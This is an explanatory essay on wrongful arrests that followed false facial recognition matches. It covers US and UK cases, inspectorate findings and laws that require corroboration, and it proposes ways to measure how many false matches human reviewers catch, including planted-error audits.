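No US agency publishes a count of wrongful arrests after false face matches. The American Civil Liberties Union's public list contained more than a dozen by the spring of 2026. The smaller counts by the Federation of American Scientists and the Legal Aid Society probably include some of the same arrests, so the totals can't be added together.

In January 2025, The Washington Post examined eight of the cases known by then. It found that police could probably have ruled out most of the people before arresting them with basic police work, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos or, in one case, following up fingerprints and DNA left at the scene. These checks don't require skill at comparing faces.

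Beyond the famous cases, the newspaper obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified through face recognition without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but contrary to the sixth premise, detectives had not corroborated the matches before arresting them.

### Robert Williams

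In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a shop in Detroit. City police sent a poorly lit still from the security video to the Michigan State Police. An examiner there chose an out-of-date driving licence photograph of Robert Williams from a list of 243 candidates, and the state police sent the match back as an investigative lead.

A Detroit detective then put Williams in a photo line-up. The witness, a security contractor, had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to obtain a warrant. They arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

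The examiner made the first mistake by choosing anyone from such a poor picture. The detective's check could hardly have caught it, because the contractor had no memory of the thief. She compared Williams's face with the same blurred video the examiner had used, but she had less training and only six faces to choose from. The police still counted her choice as an eyewitness identification.

The judge who signed the warrant was another possible safeguard. But according to the ACLU, which represented Williams, the police did not explain in their application that the witness had never seen the thief in person, so the judge could not take that weakness into account.

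### Porcha Woodruff

Detroit had already adopted its rule requiring a second examiner and a supervisor when police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. A man had been robbed and carjacked the month before, and police searched with a picture of a woman from security video. The search returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff.

This time the witness was the victim, who had met the culprits. Argueta and colleagues report that police showed him a line-up containing an old driving licence photograph of Woodruff, although a newer one existed. He picked her photograph. Woodruff was about eight months pregnant, but he had not mentioned a pregnancy when he described the female culprit.

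The unit's review had missed a false match, but the clearest failure came afterwards, when nobody acted on Woodruff's pregnancy. A detective who visited her before seeking a warrant would have seen that she was pregnant, and could have rechecked the video and spoken to the victim again. Police arrested her at home while she was getting her children ready for school, and held her for about 11 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks. James White, then the city's police chief, blamed poor investigative work rather than the software.

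White's explanation is largely right, but it does not help the police defence, which relies on investigative work to catch the software's errors. The old photograph also needlessly weakened the check, because a witness who sees only how a woman looked years ago can't rule her out by how she looks now.

Woodruff sued, and lost in 2025. US courts have long treated an eyewitness's identification as grounds for probable cause unless police have reason to doubt it. A department can therefore forbid arrests on a face match alone and still allow an arrest if police use the match to put someone in a line-up and a witness identifies that person.

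### Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A face search pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo's police chief later said the software belonged to the neighbouring West Fargo police and that his senior staff had not known about it.

A Fargo detective compared the bank video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and judged that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's. No witness had identified her and nobody from Fargo had called her when US marshals arrested her in July. She spent more than five months in jail, most of it in Tennessee waiting for officers to take her to North Dakota.

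Her lawyer then obtained her bank records, showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

In this case a detective reviewed the match, but he did so instead of seeking corroboration. He repeated the software's comparison using more photographs of the same woman. Her bank records were available, and they were enough to clear her once somebody looked at them. Her distance from the crimes should also have made the police more careful, because a match to someone 1,200 miles away needs an explanation of how she got there.

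The later stages gave her little protection. Courts that handle transfers between states mostly check that the paperwork is in order and that it names the right prisoner, as it did in her case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) mentions that the city faced a lawsuit that year over an arrest linked to a face match. Fargo's police chief has publicly acknowledged errors in the Lipps case.

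### What the cases can't show

We can't calculate a failure rate from known wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many arrests in the United States have followed a face match, and the known errors are only those that somebody discovered and made public. Lipps had bank records and a lawyer who looked for them. Someone with no alibi might plead guilty to a minor charge without learning that the police had used face recognition. We can't get an error rate by dividing a dozen arrests by hundreds of thousands of searches, and we can't assume these three cases are typical.

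Police reply that they investigate most leads properly and that many leads solve serious crimes. According to the NYPD's question-and-answer page, the department's 2,510 possible matches for 2019 included 68 in murder cases, 66 in rapes, 386 in robberies, 277 in felony assaults and 525 in grand larcenies, together just over half of the total. Some of these crimes might have gone unsolved without the software.

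Detectives also don't seem to arrest everyone the unit names. In the department's 2018 figures, 853 of 1,851 possible matches had not led to an arrest by the time O'Neill wrote. Detectives presumably dropped some of those leads because they found an alibi or another reason to think the person was innocent. Others may have stalled because a victim stopped cooperating, or may still have been under investigation. The department hasn't said how many leads belonged to each group, though the number dropped because the person seemed innocent would be direct evidence for the sixth premise.

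In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits face recognition with helping police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". That claim covers more than searches of stored images. Those searches can also help police identify missing or dead people, according to a government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). They may be very useful, but that does not show how carefully detectives investigate a suspect.

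All these figures measure benefits, which could occur whether corroboration was good or bad. A detective who arrested everyone the unit named would also solve many crimes if most of the names were right.

### What British inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published the broadest recent look at everyday practice on 11 November 2026. Its report covered retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. These searches use pictures that police already have rather than live scans of a crowd.

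Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators didn't know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Some "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries". In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces.

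The most damaging finding for the police defence is that these investigators didn't know they were supposed to make a check. This is a different problem from careless officers skipping one when they are busy, and neither better software nor a more skilful examiner would fix it.

The inspectors referred to "some" investigators and "a small number" of cases, which is consistent with most officers doing the job properly. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the report's acknowledgement of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police were committed to using it responsibly.

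Police run so many face searches that even rare failures to check a match matter. CaraComp gives the inspectorate's figure as 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 per cent, or about 215,600, returned at least one possible match. If investigators acted against someone without checking the match in only one in 1,000 of those searches, it would happen more than 200 times a year.

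Most of those possible matches are probably wrong or don't help the investigation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland obtained 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, about 2 per cent. Those searches covered two databases, one of them for images of child abuse, so the figure may not apply to the rest of Britain. It also counts something different from the 74 per cent, which includes any face the software put forward. But the gap between the two figures gives some idea of how many faces people have to rule out.

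CaraComp also reports that police didn't always log their use of the technology. This makes missing corroboration harder to detect, because an inspector reading an arrest file may not be able to tell that the case began with a face search.

Weaknesses in police investigations generally are another reason to doubt that ordinary detective work is a dependable last check. In September 2026 the same inspectorate published assessments of how well 13 forces investigated crime. It rated none as good, four as adequate, seven as needing to improve and two as inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). Officers were still struggling with some basic requirements of an investigation. The ratings cover all crimes, not just cases with a face match, but a detective who follows up a match has the same training, supervisors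 and workload as for any other case.

### The Osorio ruling

American courts are starting to consider whether police may arrest someone on an uncorroborated face match. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, alleging that Kilmer had relied on a face match alone.

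On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech reports that he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined to give Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. This doctrine protects officials from personal lawsuits unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio hadn't identified such a rule.

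Police had a warrant in this case, but Meredith found "good reason" to believe that a judge would not have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio. Police often cite a warrant as proof that somebody independent checked the evidence, but a judge can provide that check only if the detective discloses that the evidence is a face match.

At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling. This ruling also concerns an arrest with no corroboration, so a detective who had held a line-up first would have a much stronger defence, even though the line-up might add little evidence.

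According to the complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If Osorio's account is right, the policy didn't stop the detective. The prospect of paying damages may influence officers more than the policy did, at least those who hear about the case.

### Rules that require other evidence first

Under a 2024 Maryland law, a face match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and police must support it with additional, independently obtained evidence. This requirement would rule out the arrest Osorio describes. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, and Florida legislators considered their own bill in 2026.

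The effect of a rule like Maryland's depends heavily on what evidence courts accept as independent. If they accept a witness's choice from a line-up, much as the trial judge in Francisco Arteaga's case did, police can satisfy the rule with evidence that the match has already contaminated.

Indiana requires corroboration earlier in the investigation. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that he committed the crime. The same law requires police to choose fillers who fit the witness's description and to record how confident the witness is, according to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*. Psychologists' guidelines, which Argueta and colleagues cite, had already recommended that police have evidence against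 a person before putting him in any line-up.

The order matters. In the phone shop case, Indiana's rule would require the detective to find other evidence against Cole before showing his picture to the shop assistant. If he is innocent, she probably won't find any, and the assistant will never see his picture and pick him by mistake. A witness's memory is hard to restore once she has seen a lookalike and decided that he is the robber. If police find the real robber later, she may still have Cole's face in mind.

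The weak point of the Indiana law is the phrase "other evidence", because the law doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be or require evidence that would be unlikely to fit a lookalike. A detective might argue that Cole's build and beard are enough, or that his living near the shop is. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that.

Detroit's rule is the strictest of these. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match or on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they may hold a line-up. Williams received $300,000, and the city agreed to train officers on the risks of face recognition and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

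These terms address both failures in his case. Under them, the police could not have shown the contractor the line-up, and her choice from it could not have justified an arrest.

Strict rules may also lead police to use the technology less. Detroit's searches fell from 102 in 2023 to nine in 2025. Running fewer searches puts fewer innocent people at risk, but it also reduces the benefit that police describe. The decline began in 2024, before the settlement could have had its full effect, and the city's limits on which crimes qualify probably explain part of the decline.

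Some detectives may have stopped asking for searches because they knew they couldn't find the evidence the rules require. If so, the rules are preventing arrests that would have been based on the match alone. Others may have given up leads they could have corroborated with a few days' work. Detroit could distinguish the two reasons by asking detectives why they didn't request a search in cases that qualified and had a usable picture.

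## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

The experiments and cases above show that reviewers can miss false matches, but not how many they stop in ordinary police work. If NYPD examiners picked out 100 innocent lookalikes like Cole this year, their colleagues and supervisors might let through 30 of the names, or only one. The number depends on what share of false matches each review step catches, which a police force can measure only if it collects the right data.

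### What a catch rate requires

As a fraction, the catch rate of a step is

false matches rejected ÷ (false matches rejected + false matches accepted).

Calculating either number requires knowing whether each match was correct. A candidate the reviewer rejected may have been the right person, so not every rejection is a caught error. An accepted candidate may be a false match that nobody ever discovers.

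Counting supervisors' refusals isn't enough to measure what share of errors they catch, because the count leaves out the false matches they approve. Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 proposed matches and refuse ten, all of them false. If the first supervisor's 100 contained only those ten false matches and the second's contained 40 false matches, their catch rates are 100 per cent and 25 per cent, even though the department's records would look the same for both.

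Arrests are an even worse guide, because police can arrest someone after a false match and let someone go after a true one. Both happened during trials of live face recognition in London. In one case, the software mistook a passer-by for someone on the police list, but a fingerprint check showed that the passer-by was wanted for something else, and officers arrested them. In another, the software identified someone correctly, but the list was out of date and the police no longer wanted them.

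According to one claim, the NYPD stopped tracking the accuracy of its matches in 2015. Its published totals don't show how many matches were wrong. That fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because the department might keep the number without publishing it. However, when a council member asked about false positives in 2025, officials gave no error rate, although a low one would have been a good answer.

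### London's live trials

Live face recognition comes closest to a field measurement of how many errors reviewers catch. Police set up cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When a face scores above the threshold, the software alerts officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. Anyone stopped can show identification or give a fingerprint, so police usually learn within minutes whether a match the officers accepted was correct.

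Fussey and Murray observed six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The system produced 42 alerts, excluding one repeated alert and three that came before officers were in position. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and checked the other 22, of whom 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

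Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts the officers rejected, so the catch rate can't be calculated exactly. The officers caught at most 16 of 30 false matches, or 53 per cent, if all 16 rejected alerts were false and the four people lost in the crowd were true matches. If those four were also false matches, the rate falls to 16 of 34, or 47 per cent.

The real figure may be lower, because officers can also reject true matches. In the last trial, officers on the street stopped four people whom the control room decided were not credible matches. Three were false matches, but the fourth was a wanted person. If the control room was also right about three-quarters of the 16 people nobody checked, and the four lost people were true matches, officers caught 12 of 26 false matches, or 46 per cent. The three-quarters rate comes from only four cases, which is far too few for a reliable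 estimate.

The officers got better with practice. They accepted the first seven of the 42 alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by with a much older woman. From then on they rejected 16 alerts and stopped eight people in error, so they may have caught up to two-thirds of the false matches.

### A presumption in favour of stopping people

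Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers heard at briefings that an alert was never enough by itself, but at one briefing an officer also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded" to it. When officers in the control van disagreed about a match, their policy was to stop the person. They sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deciding, and each time, officers tried to stop the person.

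Time pressure made this worse. At the first two trials, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person would walk past them within seconds. At one of these trials, the system produced only one alert in ten hours, and officers accepted it even though it was wrong.

The Met also gave street officers handheld devices, partly so that they could check the control room's decisions. This second check only added stops, because street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted but often overruled its decisions not to stop someone. They received each alert at the same time as the control room, so they could act before it had decided. In one case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was not the person on the watchlist, and the control room later judged the match not credible.

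A second reviewer protects innocent people only if both reviewers must accept a match before police act on it. If two independent reviewers each accept 30 per cent of false matches, 9 per cent get through when both must accept, but 51 per cent get through when either reviewer's acceptance is enough for a stop. The same problem arose in the Trevis Williams case, where a second unit's match led to an arrest after the first unit had found nobody.

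### Recent figures from London and Western Australia

False alerts are now much rarer. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Officers didn't stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested no one. Eight of the ten were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

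If officers rejected the alerts for all four people they didn't stop, they caught 40 per cent of the errors. Some of the four may instead have disappeared into a crowd. With only ten cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's record for this year, is harder to interpret. It lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October, with about 2,900 alerts. It classes 17 as "false confirmed" and none as "false unconfirmed", but doesn't define "confirmed". The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls a true alert confirmed if officers have spoken to the person and established who they are. If the Met uses the word the same way for false alerts, officers stopped all 17 people and caught none of the errors on screen. But it may use the word for any alert that officers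 agreed was false.

About 50 other alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed, which suggests that officers accepted the match but never checked the person's identity. If a third of those were wrong, the number of false alerts would double. The record also has gaps. For one day in Bromley, it lists seven alerts and four arrests but doesn't class any of the alerts as true or false.

Most of the improvement in the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition since 2019 seems to have come before any officer looked at an alert. At least 14 of 42 alerts were false in the early trials, compared with a known 17 of about 2,900 in 2026. The force has raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.64, which probably explains some of the drop, though the scores may not be comparable if the software has changed. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* defends its use of the software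 partly on the ground that "technology never replaces professional judgement", but innocent people can benefit a great deal from fewer false alerts even if reviewers are no better at catching them.

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests in a trial that finished in October. Nine alerts were wrong. The force says officers check every alert before acting, but it doesn't say whether they rejected these nine on screen or found the mistakes after speaking to the people. Only rejections on screen would count towards the reviewers' catch rate. Even if officers rejected all nine on screen, that would be weak evidence of an excellent catch rate, because reviewers who catch 72 per cent of false matches would catch all nine about one time in 20.

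Smaller trials are even less useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match. With one false match, the catch rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

Police usually publish errors as a share of all faces scanned. In Western Australia, that rate was 0.00065 per cent. Fussey (2025) objects that this measure makes any system look accurate, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist. As a share of alerts, Western Australia's error rate was 3 per cent. The second rate is more useful to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert, but it doesn't show how often officers catch false alerts.

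### Why old footage is different

These figures can't be applied directly to a search like the one in the phone shop case. London's watchlists in 2026 held around 18,000 images, while police galleries can contain millions, and therefore closer lookalikes. Live systems usually raise no alert, whereas a search of old footage normally returns a full list of candidates. Police choose where to put a live camera, but must use whatever picture the shop's camera recorded.

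An officer in a van may have seconds to judge a match, while an examiner searching old footage can spend an hour comparing details such as the ears. This is a reason to expect examiners to catch a larger share of errors, but they also have to reject many more lookalikes.

A match from old footage is also much harder to verify than a live one. In a live match, a fingerprint can settle whether the person in the street is the person on the watchlist. With old footage, a detective who visits Cole and checks his identification will confirm that he is Daniel Cole, but she still won't know whether he is the man in the video. In some cases she may never find out, so the police can't measure a catch rate just by waiting to learn which matches were correct.

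### Planting known errors

One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to put known errors into their normal work and count how many they find. The testers know the correct answers because they created the errors. Dror and Wertheim used this method when they added altered candidate lists to fingerprint examiners' casework.

Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener must flag it. The screener then finds out that the threat wasn't real, or that they missed it. Managers can measure how many planted threats each screener finds, and screeners get regular feedback, which face examiners often lack. The results are less useful if screeners learn to recognise the planted pictures.

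Some crime laboratories run blind proficiency tests, in which a manager submits a made-up case as if it were real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced these tests in 2015. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Blind tests are useful because people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested, but realistic cases take effort to prepare.

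Police departments can also plant errors in reports drafted by AI. Draft One, software from the body camera maker Axon, writes a first draft of a police report from a camera's audio. Departments can have it insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report. This tests whether officers read the draft, but an officer who deletes an absurd sentence might still miss a plausible error, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person.

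Rejecting a planted match between a man of 20 and a man of 70 shows only that the reviewer looked at the pictures. To find out whether the reviewer would reject a closer false match, such as the one to Cole, the department has to plant lookalikes as close as those its software finds.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, in a task that resembled baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained a tool, 16 per cent when 10 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need more convincing before they report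 something.

The evidence is mixed on whether people checking faces miss more false identities when these are rare. Papesh and Goldinger found this effect in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), but Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell did not find it in an earlier experiment, *Finding needles in haystacks* (2010).

If the effect applies to police work, it mainly weakens the later checks. Most faces on an examiner's list belong to the wrong person, so the examiner expects to reject them. By the time a match reaches the supervisor, two people have accepted it, and the supervisor may approve dozens of good matches in a row. The better the first two reviewers are, the fewer false matches the supervisor sees and the easier it is to miss one. London's officers face a similar problem, since only about one in 170 alerts in 2026 was known to be false.

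If a police department plants many false matches in a supervisor's queue to measure how many the supervisor catches, the supervisor will become more suspicious and the measured catch rate will be too high. The department should therefore plant them sparingly and over a long period.

### An audit a police unit could run

The first part of an audit could test the examiner. Volunteers whose photos aren't in the gallery would walk past ordinary shop security cameras, some wearing caps or in poor light. A detective who knew about the test would submit stills from the footage as normal requests. Every candidate would be a false match, so the correct answer would always be to report no match.

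The number of tests depends on how precise the result needs to be. For a margin of error of d, with 95 per cent confidence, the audit needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

tests, where p is the true catch rate. Since nobody knows p beforehand, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

| Margin of error | Planted false matches needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 25 |
| 10 percentage points | 97 |
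| 5 percentage points | 385 |

About 100 tests a year would be a reasonable start. If examiners correctly named nobody in 70 of them, their true success rate would probably be between 61 and 79 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a strong check from a weak one, but not to detect a small improvement from one year to the next. Even if examiners got all 100 right, they might still make mistakes in up to about 3 per cent of such searches.

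These tests wouldn't reveal much about the later reviewers. If examiners wrongly proposed someone in 20 of the 100 searches, the second reviewer would see only 20 false matches, and the margin of error on that reviewer's catch rate would be about 22 points. So the audit needs to plant about 100 more false matches at the second review and another 100 at the supervisor's review. These should be lookalikes that a trained examiner has already accepted. To find them, five examiners from other forces could each search with the same 100 stills. At the same error rate, they would make about 100 wrong choices, though some would involve the same faces.

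If the NYPD still has about as many possible matches as in 2019, planting 100 false matches a year at one step would mean about two a week, or roughly 4 per cent of the matches at that step. Reviewing them at 26 minutes each would take about 43 hours a year. Making the videos and keeping the tests secret would probably take longer.

The audit should also include volunteers whose photographs the unit has added to the gallery, to check that reviewers don't reject every candidate. Most of the gallery's photographs show real people with arrest records, so the audit team would have to intercept any wrong name before police acted on it.

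An outside body should run the tests and publish the results for each step. In New York, that could be the inspector general for the police, whose 2026 study found weaknesses in the NYPD's record keeping.

Planted matches can't test corroboration, because the detective who submits them knows they are fake. Instead, the inspectors could take a random sample of about 100 arrests that followed a real face match and record what independent evidence the detective had before each arrest. This would show how often detectives follow the corroboration rule, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even when nobody ever learns whether the match was right.
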